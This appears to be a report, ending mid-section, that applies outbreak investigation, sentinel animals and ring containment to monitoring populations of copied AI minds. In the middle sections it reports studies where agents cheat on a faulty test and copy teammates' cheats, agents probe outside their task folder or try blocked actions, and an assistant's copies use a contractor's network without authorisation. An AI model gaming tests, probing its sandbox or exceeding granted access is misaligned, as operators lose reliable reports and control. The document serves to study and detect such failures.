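# Sentinel surveillance and ring containment as models for monitoring populations of copied digital minds

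## Copied minds, outbreaks and the terms needed to compare them

Sentinel surveillance monitors a large population by watching either a small, well-chosen part of it, such as a handful of clinics, or an animal species that falls ill sooner than people do. Ring containment aims to stop an outbreak by finding the people around each known case, separating them from others and vaccinating them, while leaving the rest of the population alone. Health authorities use both methods against infectious disease. Miners took canaries underground for a purpose similar to that of sentinel surveillance.

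Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers expect that minds will one day run as software and that people will copy them in large numbers. Copies of one mind would begin with the same abilities and the same faults. Anyone running thousands of them would want to detect failures early and keep them from spreading to other copies. Epidemiologists, who study how disease moves through populations, have long worked on both problems, so their methods are a natural place to start. Assessing whether those methods would work for copied minds requires a few terms from each field.

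### Digital minds and copies

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an emulated brain or an advanced AI system. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) describes in detail a world of emulated brains, which he calls "ems". An em is a computing device that mimics the signals of one particular human brain closely enough to keep that person's mental habits and style. An AI system gets its abilities from training on data rather than from copying a particular brain.

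Researchers define "digital mind" differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, counts only computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050, although the sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) instead uses outward traits: steady goals, a coherent personality, general intelligence, and the abilities to learn and to act in a complex environment. A system need not have all of them to qualify. Monitoring does not require settling whether a system has experiences, because a copy that leaks its users' secrets does the same damage either way.

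Copying sets these minds furthest apart from human ones. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from the fact that anyone with spare hardware can copy a program quickly and exactly. A few digital minds could therefore multiply exponentially until some constraint stopped them. An operator could also delete a mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, whereas human pregnancy takes nine months.

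In Hanson's scenario, an employer trains one em for a job and then copies it a million times. A machine reads the em's mental state as bits, sends them to blank hardware and loads them there, and the new em starts with exactly the memories of the old one. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most ems would descend from a few hundred humans. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, puts the possible size of each line of descent at billions or even trillions.

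Those figures are for a single scenario that assumes cheap emulation and light regulation. Based on likely uses and trends in computer chips, Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. His 95% interval spans several orders of magnitude, and he counts minds of every origin together, without estimating the size of any one family of copies.

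In this report, a copy is one running instance of a digital mind, with its own memory and inputs but the same starting state as the other copies. A copy population is all the running copies that descend from one original. Hanson's term "clan", the set of all em copies of the same human, has a similar meaning.

### What copies share and what they do not

Copies share whatever was in the original at the moment of copying. For an em, that means a lifetime of memories, along with skills, temperament and desires. For an AI system, it means above all the weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the system responds to what it reads. In both cases, the copies inherit the original's values and defects. If an em picks up a bad habit while learning its job and is then copied a million times, every copy will start work with that habit.

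From then on the copies diverge. Two copies would stay in identical states as long as their inputs matched and neither machine made an error, but operators make copies to give them different work, so the inputs rarely match for long. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A household's AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies begin identical, but each has its own task and memory. Some measure the network and others consult an outside service. Three months later federal agents call about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network, and nobody can establish which AI approved it.

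A mind can also be copied partway through its life, which complicates the family tree. Suppose a copy learns something false on Monday and becomes the template for fifty more on Tuesday. All fifty inherit the error, which the rest of the copy population never had. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history and to be able to afford saving an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time. An investigator with such records could see where a branch began.

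Philosophers disagree about whether all these copies are many minds or one. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several answers for present language models. On one of them, a single "helpful assistant" mind is present on every server that runs the model. On others, a mind begins and ends with an instance of activity. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) relays a list of six possible boundaries for an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the model together with the software and situation around it. An outbreak investigator doesn't need to settle the question and can count running copies, because those are what an operator can inspect and switch off.

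### Detection, confirmation, containment

*Lesson 6* of a course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines an outbreak as more cases of a disease than expected in a given place or group over a given period. It lists thirteen steps for investigating an outbreak, while the World Health Organization (WHO) divides its early-warning work into four steps. Most of these steps fit a shorter sequence of detecting a signal, confirming the cases and containing the spread.

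*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO analysts look for outbreaks by scanning news reports, social media, government websites and messages from partners around the clock for anything unusual. They discard a potential signal, monitor it for up to a week or two, or ask the country concerned to verify it. In the paper's worked example, an analyst finds a press report of unexpected deaths, with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea, in the north of an unnamed country. It looks like cholera, but the analyst checks past records and finds that cholera is rare in that area and that the share of patients dying is high even for cholera. WHO's disease experts agree to treat the report as a signal.

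In the example, WHO's country office confirms the signal with the health ministry the next day. WHO then calls the signal an "event" and assesses its risk. Confirmation matters because reported cases can rise without an outbreak. CDC lists causes such as a change in reporting rules, a laboratory error, and a new doctor who reports cases more diligently than the last one. A resort town may record more illness because more people are staying there.

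Investigators also have to decide what counts as a case. A case definition sets out the signs of the illness and usually limits them by time, place and person. Many definitions have grades: a confirmed case normally has laboratory proof, a probable one has the typical signs without it, and a suspected or possible one has fewer of the signs. During the 2026 outbreak of Ebola disease from the Bundibugyo virus, for example, WHO's *Alert and response* page for 11 November listed 11,197 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and, separately, 522 suspected ones. A loose definition helps to show the extent of the problem early in an investigation, but a tighter one is better later, when investigators test explanations and false cases would mislead them.

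In a population of copies, a case is a copy that meets a stated definition of the failure its operators are watching for, such as "any copy started since 1 March that deleted a user's files without an instruction to do so". CDC's course warns against writing the suspected cause into the definition, a common mistake that would be easy to repeat with copies. If investigators suspect a particular shared document, they must count file-deleting copies whether or not those copies read it. Otherwise every case will have read the document by definition, and investigators can't test their suspicion by comparing cases with other copies.

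Containment is logically the last step, but it often starts earlier. CDC notes that health workers usually begin control measures as soon as they know an outbreak's source and how it spreads, which may be early or late in the investigation. Agencies sometimes respond to a single case when the disease is severe or could spread.

### How fast an outbreak grows

Three quantities describe the growth of an outbreak. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. The generation time is the average time between the infection of one person and the infection of someone they infect (Champredon and Dushoff, 2015, *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*). The growth rate, r, is the exponential rate at which new cases increase early in the outbreak. All three apply to a failure that passes from copy to copy, but R has no meaning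 for a failure that many copies develop separately from a common cause.

If R is 2, one case causes two new cases, those two cause four, and the tenth generation contains 2^10, or 1,024, new cases. The table also shows the running total and the time needed to reach each generation under two illustrative generation times.

| Generation | New cases | Total so far | Time elapsed, generation time of 5 days | Time elapsed, generation time of 1 hour |
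|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 days | 2 hours |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 25 days | 5 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 50 days | 10 hours |

R is 2 in both outbreaks, yet one takes seven weeks to reach a size that the other reaches in a working day. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022) makes the general point that R carries no information about time. R does indicate how much transmission has to be prevented. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1, so with an R of 2 a health service has to prevent more than half of all transmissions to make the outbreak shrink. If its measures bring R down to 0.8, one case leads on average to 0.8 new cases, then 0.64, and so on, for an average total of five cases including the first.

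*How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) shows how the three quantities are related. If every case takes the same time T to cause the next ones, then R = e^(rT), where e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r. With an R of 2 and a T of five days, r is about 0.139 per day and new cases double every five days, as the table implies.

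Real intervals vary, and this variation speeds up an outbreak because quick transmissions start their own chains early, which more than makes up for the slow ones. In a common simple model, where infected people stay infectious for widely varying lengths of time, the relation becomes R = 1 + rT. With the same R of 2 and average interval of five days, r is 0.2 per day and cases double in about three and a half days.

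Epidemiologists mostly run this calculation backwards, because they can read r off the daily counts but have to infer R. For the 1918 influenza, Wallinga and Lipsitch used a growth rate of 0.20 per day from American cities and an average interval of 2.85 days from a later study of Japanese households. Their estimate of R was 1.57 under the simple model, 1.77 if all intervals were equal, and 1.73 using the observed spread of intervals. Such estimates are vulnerable to errors in the generation time. When Parag and colleagues assumed a generation time a third too short in a simulated Ebola epidemic, their estimates of R shifted but the growth rate hardly changed. It is easy to underestimate the generation time early in an outbreak because, as Champredon and Dushoff explain, the long intervals have not finished yet, so investigators see mainly the short ones.

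### Where the evidence comes from

No population of copied digital minds exists, so nobody has observed a failure spreading through one. Shiller calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now. The evidence on digital populations comes from computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and from AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Worms spread among computers that run the same software, but those computers have no goals or character that an infection could alter.

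AI agents come closer, because an operator can start many of them from one model, and they will share its weights while working on different tasks and exchanging messages. They are still an imperfect stand-in for a lasting digital mind. Shiller sees a stark contrast in the capacity to learn and develop between present AI systems and animals, whose behaviour changes slowly with their particular experiences. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so what it retains between tasks is mostly what it or someone else has written down. Its boundaries are also looser. Arbel and colleagues point out that a "single" agent today is often a group of instances running on several different models.

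Many agents also last only as long as one task. That alone would not disqualify them, since most of Hanson's ems are temporary too, and many finish their work within a subjective hour. But even an em that works for an hour has a lifetime of memories, while a newly started agent has its training, its instructions and whatever notes it can read.

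## Does a failure spread between copies or strike them all at once?

When many copies of one mind fail in the same week, the failure may have spread from copy to copy, or each copy may have failed separately for the same reason. The two can look alike at first, and a response that stops one may have no effect on the other. Epidemiologists try to make the same distinction early in an investigation. They call an outbreak propagated if it spreads from person to person, and common-source if everyone caught the illness from the same thing.

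### Common-source and propagated outbreaks

CDC describes a common-source outbreak in which visitors to a county fair fell ill with a dangerous strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Investigators found a strong link between the illness and drinks with ice from one vendor. The well that supplied that part of the fairground was unchlorinated and close to manure pits and a septic tank. Dye that investigators poured into the bathroom of the workers' dormitory turned up in the well water. A visitor's risk depended on what they drank, whereas the risk of measles depends on whom a person meets, because each patient catches it from an earlier one.

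A common source can expose people once, as a single meal does, or over a much longer period. CDC illustrates a continuous source with the salmonella outbreak of 2008 and 2009, when Americans kept eating contaminated peanut butter for many months. National Geographic describes mixed epidemics, which begin with a common source and continue when the first patients infect other people.

The main clue is the epidemic curve, a chart of new cases by when symptoms began. After a single brief exposure, cases rise steeply, fall more gradually and all begin within one incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms. A continuous source produces a plateau, and a source that comes and goes produces a jagged line. In theory, an outbreak that spreads from person to person produces taller and taller peaks, each one incubation period after the last.

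CDC analyzes a 2001 outbreak of hepatitis A at a Massachusetts sandwich shop. Symptoms appear 15 to 50 days after exposure, so the cases from one brief exposure should all begin within 35 days of each other. The first case began in the week of 28 October and the last in the week of 18 November, which fits. Counting back the average incubation period of about a month from the peak, in the week of 4 November, puts the exposure in early October. Counting back the minimum of two weeks from the first case puts it in the middle of the month. A restaurant employee, whose doctors diagnosed hepatitis A in mid-October, had been working while infectious around that time.

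Few propagated outbreaks show the classic peaks, because successive waves overlap. The number of visible peaks also depends on how much time each bar of the chart covers. CDC's charts of a salmonella outbreak from crab cakes at a church fundraiser in Maryland show one peak when each bar covers a day and three when each covers six hours.

Investigators therefore also compare the cases with people who stayed well. After an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in Louisiana in 1990, they found that 25 of 27 patients had shopped at one grocery store, compared with 28 of 54 healthy residents. The odds of having shopped there were 11.6 times higher among the patients. Further questioning led investigators to a machine that sprayed mist over the vegetables, and a laboratory found the same bacterium in its water. The method depends on some people not having been exposed. If every resident had shopped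 at that store, the comparison could not have linked it to the disease.

### Three ways for many copies to fail

Copies can fail together in three ways. They may inherit a defect from the original, encounter the same trigger in their shared environment (such as a web page or a code library), or pass the failure to one another. This report calls the first two kinds shared-cause failures and the third kind transmitted failures.

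Two of these routes appear in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay by Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact. Anderson distinguishes "agent-agent spread", in which bad ideas or behaviours move between agents, from "environment-agent spread", in which some feature of a shared environment changes the behaviour of every agent that encounters it. Anderson's examples of such environments are a very common website and the single code repository on which a whole AI laboratory works. One bad file there could reach far more agents than anyone expected. How many would fail depends on why the file has its effect, and Anderson notes several possible explanations.

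| Type of failure | Which copies fail | When new cases appear | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in defect | Any copy that meets the conditions for it | In step with the number of running copies and how often those conditions arise | Correcting or withdrawing the version |
| Trigger in a shared environment | Copies that read or use the same thing | After the thing appears or changes | Removing the thing or blocking access to it |
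| Passing between copies | Copies in touch with earlier cases or with what those cases wrote | After earlier cases, at intervals that depend on how often copies communicate | Breaking contact or protecting the exposed copies |

Files make the last two rows hard to tell apart. If an outsider plants a misleading document and a thousand copies read it, the document acts like the fairground well. If a failing copy wrote it, the document is a carrier artifact, meaning a file, message or stored memory that can pass a failure to whoever reads it. If copies misled by the outsider's document then write similar documents, the outbreak is mixed. An investigator therefore needs to know who wrote each file, when they wrote it, and who read it.

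Contact tracing and ring vaccination work only for the failures in the third row. Suppose an operator runs 100,000 copies with a built-in defect, and each day one copy in a thousand meets the conditions that trigger it. About 100 copies fail on Monday. The operator isolates them and 20 contacts of each, taking 2,100 copies out of service. On Tuesday the remaining 97,900 copies produce about 98 failures. The contacts were at no greater risk than other copies, so switching off 2,100 copies at random would have had the same benefit. If the cause is a bad shared file, the operator needs to protect the copies that can open it, many of which may never have communicated with a failed copy.

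The epidemic curve is a weaker guide for copies than for people, because copies have no natural incubation period. A defect may stay hidden until a copy gets a certain kind of task, or appear everywhere at once if a date triggers it. A failure that passes between copies every few minutes would look like a single sudden exposure on a chart with daily bars. Population growth can also distort the curve. If an operator doubles the number of running copies every day, the daily cases of a built-in defect will double too, and an analyst who looks only at the counts will calculate a reproduction number for something that doesn't spread. Dividing cases by the number of running copies avoids that mistake.

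Operators can deliberately expose a copy to a suspected source of failure, which health authorities can't do with people. An operator can start a fresh copy in an empty environment and give it the task that other copies failed. If it fails repeatedly, the cause is in the copy or the task. If it succeeds, the operator can add the shared files, then the messages from other copies, and see which addition brings the failure back.

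### Cheating among 20,111 agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used much the same approach in 17 experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in writing beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents from six frontier models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most of these agents were sessions of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

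Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated, while an honest agent failed it or reported it. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, an automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

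In some comparisons, Vaid chose what each agent would see. This is about as good as random assignment, because fresh sessions of one model start out alike and the conditions drew on the same problems. In other comparisons, the exposure depended on what the agents had done, or the figures came from different experiments, so something else could explain part of the difference. The table gives the main results for gpt-5.6-luna.

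| Comparison | Share that cheated | Did Vaid assign the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, against the first round in a team with an empty record | 7% and 33% | No, these were separate experiments |
| Told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, against not told | 44% and 6% | Yes |
| An accepted cheat in the team record, against only honest work | 94% and 4% | Apparently not, since live teammates produced the record |
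| One planted accepted cheat, against none | 96% and 44% | Yes |
| A cheat labelled accepted, against the same cheat with a note that an audit had reversed this | 96% and 68% | Yes |
| An unlabelled cheat with no warning, against the same with an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 64% and 21% | Yes |
| Network agents with a cheating neighbour, against the rest | 44% and 2% | No |

Vaid traced the rise in cheating from 7% to 33% to a single sentence that only the teams had been given, which said that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Agents could not have copied the cheating from teammates in the first round, because there was no teammate's work to copy yet. In the test of that sentence, the agents who read it worked alone and those who didn't worked in teams, so the two groups differed in more than the sentence. But if teamwork itself had encouraged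 cheating, the agents in teams should have cheated more, and they cheated far less. An operator who saw a third of a team cheat might look for one agent that had led the others, when the cause was a sentence that every agent had read separately.

Cheating did spread once a cheat was in the record, though the gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates how much. Agents who saw only honest work cheated much less than agents with an empty record. One likely reason is that the teams in which everybody stayed honest had drawn less tempting problems. The planted cheats are a fairer test. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44%, which was also the rate with the acceptance sentence alone, to 96%. For another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%.

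Vaid's results support two explanations for the copying: agents took the label as permission, and they learned the method from the code. Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labeled "accepted" than the identical cheat labeled "rejected" or left unlabeled, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Yet in most of the conditions with a "rejected" label or none, a majority still copied the cheat. An AI reviewer that read the submissions approved only one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record where other agents could read them, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

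The effect of warnings depended on timing. After a warning in the chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from one agent. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 were live. Every agent could see the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. On one of the two problems, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where the planted honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

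The cheating did not all spread from the planted cheat. That agent had six neighbours, so it can directly account for at most six of the about 21 live agents (11%) who cheated in the first round. Vaid noticed that some agents had cheated before any of their neighbours did, and ran another experiment to find out why. Among agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The networks therefore had a mixed outbreak, in which the same impossible test prompted cheating at many points and other agents copied it from there. The comparison between 44% and 2% is also weaker as a result, because neighbours faced the same problem and saw some of the same failures.

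On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A failure's reproduction number evidently depends on the task as well as the model, so an operator who measured it on one task could be badly wrong about the next.

Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and mentions another study in which an older one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

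The last two experiments examined what a copy passes on. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, at 70% against 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit spread much less readily through notes than through a teammate's working code.

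### How often copies fail together

The clearest evidence on shared-cause failures comes from *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026), in which two cancer epidemiologists followed AI agents the way medical researchers follow nurses or smokers. They ran two studies on the same nine models, treating the model as an agent's genes and the tasks it had completed as its age. In each study, they gave every agent the same tasks in the same order and recorded what it did without telling it how to behave. The design did not have agents read each other's work.

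The first study followed 200 agents through 18 data-analysis tasks each and looked for "probing", such as searching outside the task's folder or trying something the system blocked. Probing occurred in 18% of tasks, and 36% of the agents did it at least once. The rate stayed between 17% and 19% from the first tasks to the last, as expected if the tendency is built in and the population size is constant. Agents that had opened an unnecessary file earlier in a task had about twice the odds of going on to probe. The study did not assign agents to open unnecessary files, so the two behaviours may have had a common cause.

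The second study followed 106 agents through 20 tasks each. They gave a wrong answer, or none, 30% of the time. When two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Jiang and Colditz stress how differently agents with the same "genes" can behave, but the figure is also evidence of how much they have in common. If failures were independent and each agent had a 30% chance of failing, a pair would disagree whenever the first failed and the second succeeded, or the reverse:

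2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42% of pairs.

The observed disagreement is 19%, less than half the 42% expected if failures were uncorrelated. Perfect correlation would eliminate disagreement, so the implied correlation is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or roughly 0.55. If one agent failed a task, another agent on the same model had about a 68% chance of failing it too, compared with about 14% if the first agent succeeded.

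Part of this correlation arises because some tasks are harder than others for all agents, whatever model they are built on. Suppose agents fail 55% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. The average failure rate is still 30%, but independent agents would disagree in only about 30% of pairs. Comparing how agents built on different models perform on the same tasks would show how much of the agreement comes from the tasks. The estimate is also rough because the overall failure rate and the pairs may weight the models differently.

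However, for an operator running a thousand copies on one task, it hardly matters whether they fail together because of their weights or because of the task. If each copy had an independent 30% chance of failing, close to 300 would nearly always fail. With a correlation of 0.55, the standard deviation of the failure rate from task to task is about 34 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 with independent failures. Almost every copy would succeed on some tasks, and most would fail at once on others. For similar reasons, Anderson recommends that the AI systems monitoring a group of agents run on a different model, ideally from a different family.

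### The corn blight of 1970

Shared weaknesses and transmission can also combine, as American farmers found in 1970. About 85% of the country's hybrid corn seed then carried a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or cms-T, according to *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial genomes of maize CMS-S subtypes*. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and it has a few genes of its own. Corn with this trait produces no working pollen, so seed companies could make hybrids without paying people to remove the pollen-bearing tassels by hand.

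The fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight had seldom been economically important until a new strain appeared that was exceptionally damaging to cms-T corn. According to Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, the strain was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and reached the Corn Belt in 1969. In the summer of 1970, it struck the South first, then spread through Tennessee and Kentucky into Illinois, Missouri and Iowa. Bruns puts the losses at 15% of the crop and a billion dollars.

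The disease spread from field to field, so in one sense this was a propagated outbreak, but in most of the fields it reached, every plant had the same weakness. In the spring of 1970 the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that, although breeders used many different lines, "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform". Shike, in *When the Corn Died*, quotes that warning and describes a 15-acre field in Indiana planted with a new hybrid that lacked cms-T. The field stood out so clearly that farmers drove from all over to see it. A population of copies can also look more varied than it is, because its members may have different names, instructions and memories while running on identical weights.

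Uniformity is dangerous only when the shared traits include a weakness. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* makes this point and adds that a diverse population can be just as vulnerable if its members share one bad trait. American chestnut trees, for example, varied genetically, and blight still destroyed nearly all of them. In Vaid's study, the sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 were as uniform as those of any other model, but all of them resisted the cheat.

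Researchers need individuals without a shared trait to test whether that trait is to blame for a failure. Plant scientists in Wisconsin had noticed that yellow leaf blight, an earlier disease, was severe in male-sterile corn. They planted pairs of lines that were genetically identical except that one had cms-T, and only the plants with cms-T were susceptible, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025) recounts. An operator could likewise run the suspect version beside one that differs in a single respect, such as one round of training. Comparing failed copies with healthy copies of the same version would miss the defect, since both groups have it.

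The remedy was to change the seed. Hooker had seen symptoms in the autumn of 1969, but by then the seed for 1970 was already in storage. In 1971 the industry had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half a crop, and by the 1972 planting season the problem was over. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* attributes the epidemic to bad luck with a useful technology, disputing the usual view that breeders had blundered, and praises the public research that ended it. An operator could replace defective copies much faster than farmers could replace corn, but only if at least one archived version lacked the defect.

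## Canaries in mines and sentinel species

An operator who learns of a defect early can replace the faulty version before most copies have failed. Coal miners likewise needed early warning of carbon monoxide, which has no colour, taste or smell. For much of the twentieth century, they used caged canaries to detect it.

### How the mine canary worked

An explosion at the Tylorstown colliery in Wales killed 57 men in 1896. The physiologist Haldane, in *Causes de mort dans les explosions de mines et les incendies souterrains*, the French edition of his report to the British government, concluded that carbon monoxide had poisoned nearly all of them. Hemoglobin in the blood carries oxygen from the lungs to the body. Carbon monoxide binds to hemoglobin about 250 times as strongly as oxygen does, by Haldane's estimate, and keeps the oxygen out. In air with only 0.1% carbon monoxide, the gas ends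 up binding about half of a person's hemoglobin, which is around the level at which the legs give way.

Miners had trusted their lamps, which go out when oxygen runs low but give no useful sign of carbon monoxide. Haldane was sure that miners had died because they misunderstood this. One of the dead at Tylorstown lay beside a burning lamp, with 79% of his hemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide.

Carbon monoxide poisoning takes time because the gas has to build up in the blood. Haldane calculated that an adult's blood can hold about 1.1 litres of it. A resting adult breathes in roughly 6 litres of air a minute and absorbs about 60% of the carbon monoxide in it. If the air contains 0.1% carbon monoxide, the adult absorbs about 0.004 litres a minute, so the blood reaches half its capacity in about two and a quarter hours. Someone who is moving breathes more and reaches that level in about an hour.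 At 0.4%, a resting adult reaches it in about 34 minutes.

Carbon monoxide builds up in a small animal's blood much sooner than in a person's because the animal breathes far more air in proportion to its volume of blood (Yant, Patty and colleagues, 1930, *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide*). Haldane put the difference between a mouse and a resting man at about twenty to one. In air with 0.4% carbon monoxide, a mouse was visibly ill within a minute or two, while Haldane felt properly unwell only after half an hour. He had first suggested carrying a small warm-blooded animal in 1895, and the Tylorstown report advised rescuers to take a mouse in a cage. Investigators used the mouse test after 19 men died in the Snaefell mine in 1897. Rats took twice as long as mice to react, according to *Progress in State Medicine*.

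Birds soon replaced the mice. A British law of 1911 required every mine with at least 100 underground workers to keep two or more small birds (Mental Floss, *The Dark History Behind the Phrase ‘Canary in the Coal Mine’*). Canaries react so fast because birds have extra air sacs and take in oxygen both when they inhale and when they exhale, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine*. The US Bureau of Mines measured the difference, and the Colliery Guardian (1913), a mining journal, printed its results for air containing 0.25% carbon monoxide.

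| | Time in the gas | First distress | Collapse | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 minutes | After 2 minutes | After 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Mouse | 12 minutes | After 6 minutes | After 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Man | 20 minutes | Little on leaving, very sick an hour later | None | 8 hours |

The man's feelings were a poor guide, since he walked out reasonably comfortable with enough gas in his blood to make him ill for hours. If he had left when the canary fell, he would have breathed the gas for about a seventh of the time. Pigeons would have been little help, because they showed only slight distress after 11 minutes. In a weaker mixture of 0.16%, a canary was in distress within three minutes and fell off its perch in 18, but a mouse showed only slight weakness after an hour. The Bureau of Mines' *Gases Found in Coal Mines* (1916) adds that a canary always recovered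 if someone quickly moved it to good air, and was no less sensitive the next time.

Canaries tolerate low oxygen about as well as people do, so Burrell, Robertson and Oberfell (1917), in *Blackdamp in Mines*, warned exploring parties not to rely on them to detect it. Rescue parties therefore needed a lamp as well as a canary. The lamp went out when oxygen fell to about 17%, well above the 7% at which a man in one of the Bureau's experiments passed out.

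Even with carbon monoxide, canaries gave only a thin margin of safety. Yant and colleagues reported that an occasional canary was unusually tolerant and showed no symptoms until the men around it were already unwell. Birds also tended to sit still in cold air, which slowed their breathing and so their response. Harrington and Dyer (1921) reported in *Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines* that canaries quickly showed distress at 0.15% of the gas, but that anything above 0.1% quickly and seriously affected men doing hard work. Between those concentrations, men might have taken a canary's lack of distress as a sign of safety while they were being poisoned.

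Britain announced in December 1986 that it would phase out its mine canaries in favor of electronic detectors. Nautilus' *When Canaries Actually Worked in Coal Mines* (2025) quotes the BBC's explanation at the time, that detectors were cheaper in the long run and better at revealing pollutants that miners would otherwise miss. A detector also measures the gas itself, so a mine can set the alarm below the level that harms anyone.

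### What makes a good sentinel species

Canaries are one example of a sentinel animal. The US National Research Council's *Animals as Sentinels* (1991) says that an animal can give early warning of a chemical if it responds sooner than people would after the same exposure, or at a lower dose. Ideally it lives where people live and is exposed to the same contaminants at similar concentrations. It should also show detectable effects, which can range from changes in behaviour to birth defects and cancer. No species reacts exactly as humans do, so someone who understands both the chemical and the animal has to judge what a sick animal means for people.

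The review *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease* describes an ideal sentinel as one that catches the infection, survives it and shows a measurable response, but doesn't pass it on. The last condition matters for copied minds too, because an operator who deliberately exposes a copy to a failure that spreads can start an outbreak unless they control what the copy sends and writes.

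Susceptibility varies greatly between hazards. *Animals as Sentinels of Bioterrorism Agents* found some evidence that sheep and cattle could give early warning of an anthrax attack, but dogs and pigs could not. Someone watching healthy dogs after such an attack would be falsely reassured.

Chickens are close to ideal sentinels for West Nile virus and some related infections. Several American states keep small flocks outdoors, where mosquitoes bite them. The birds produce antibodies but seldom fall ill, and they carry too little virus to infect other mosquitoes. However, detection is slow because antibodies take about a week to appear and workers must then collect and test blood samples. People nearby may already be sick by the time the results arrive.

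Mussels respond faster, closing their shells when the water is bad, and the Polish city of Poznań has fitted eight of them with sensors to check its drinking water. A Czech brewery monitors the pulse of crayfish in a tank fed by its brewing water. Staff investigate only if three or more crayfish show a change, which reduces false alarms from a single animal that is ill or frightened.

A sentinel is useful only if people act on its warning. Around Minamata Bay in Japan, cats that ate mercury-contaminated fish developed convulsive movements, which people called "dancing cat fever". The cats met the main criteria for a sentinel: they ate the same food as people, fell ill before people did and had conspicuous symptoms. But no one had established the link between their illness and a danger to people, so it did not serve as a warning.

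New York had a similar experience in 1999, even though experts were on hand. Birds were dying at the Bronx Zoo while elderly people in the city were falling ill with encephalitis (brain inflammation). The zoo's veterinary pathologist suspected a connection. According to *Beyond Zoonoses in One Health*, CDC and the state health department at first resisted her efforts to get it investigated, which delayed the discovery that West Nile virus was causing both. An operator who runs a sentinel copy should therefore decide beforehand which signs will stop a release and who has the authority to stop it.

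### Why an identical copy gives no warning by itself

A canary is useful to miners because it differs from them and collapses from toxic gas sooner. An identical copy of a digital mind that meets the same trigger at the same moment as the other copies will tend to fail when they do, so watching it gives an operator no early warning.

A copy can give warning if the operator exposes it earlier, stresses it harder, runs it faster, makes it more sensitive or watches it more closely than the other copies. The operator can combine these methods, but they detect different failures and raise different doubts.

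#### Earlier exposure and canary releases

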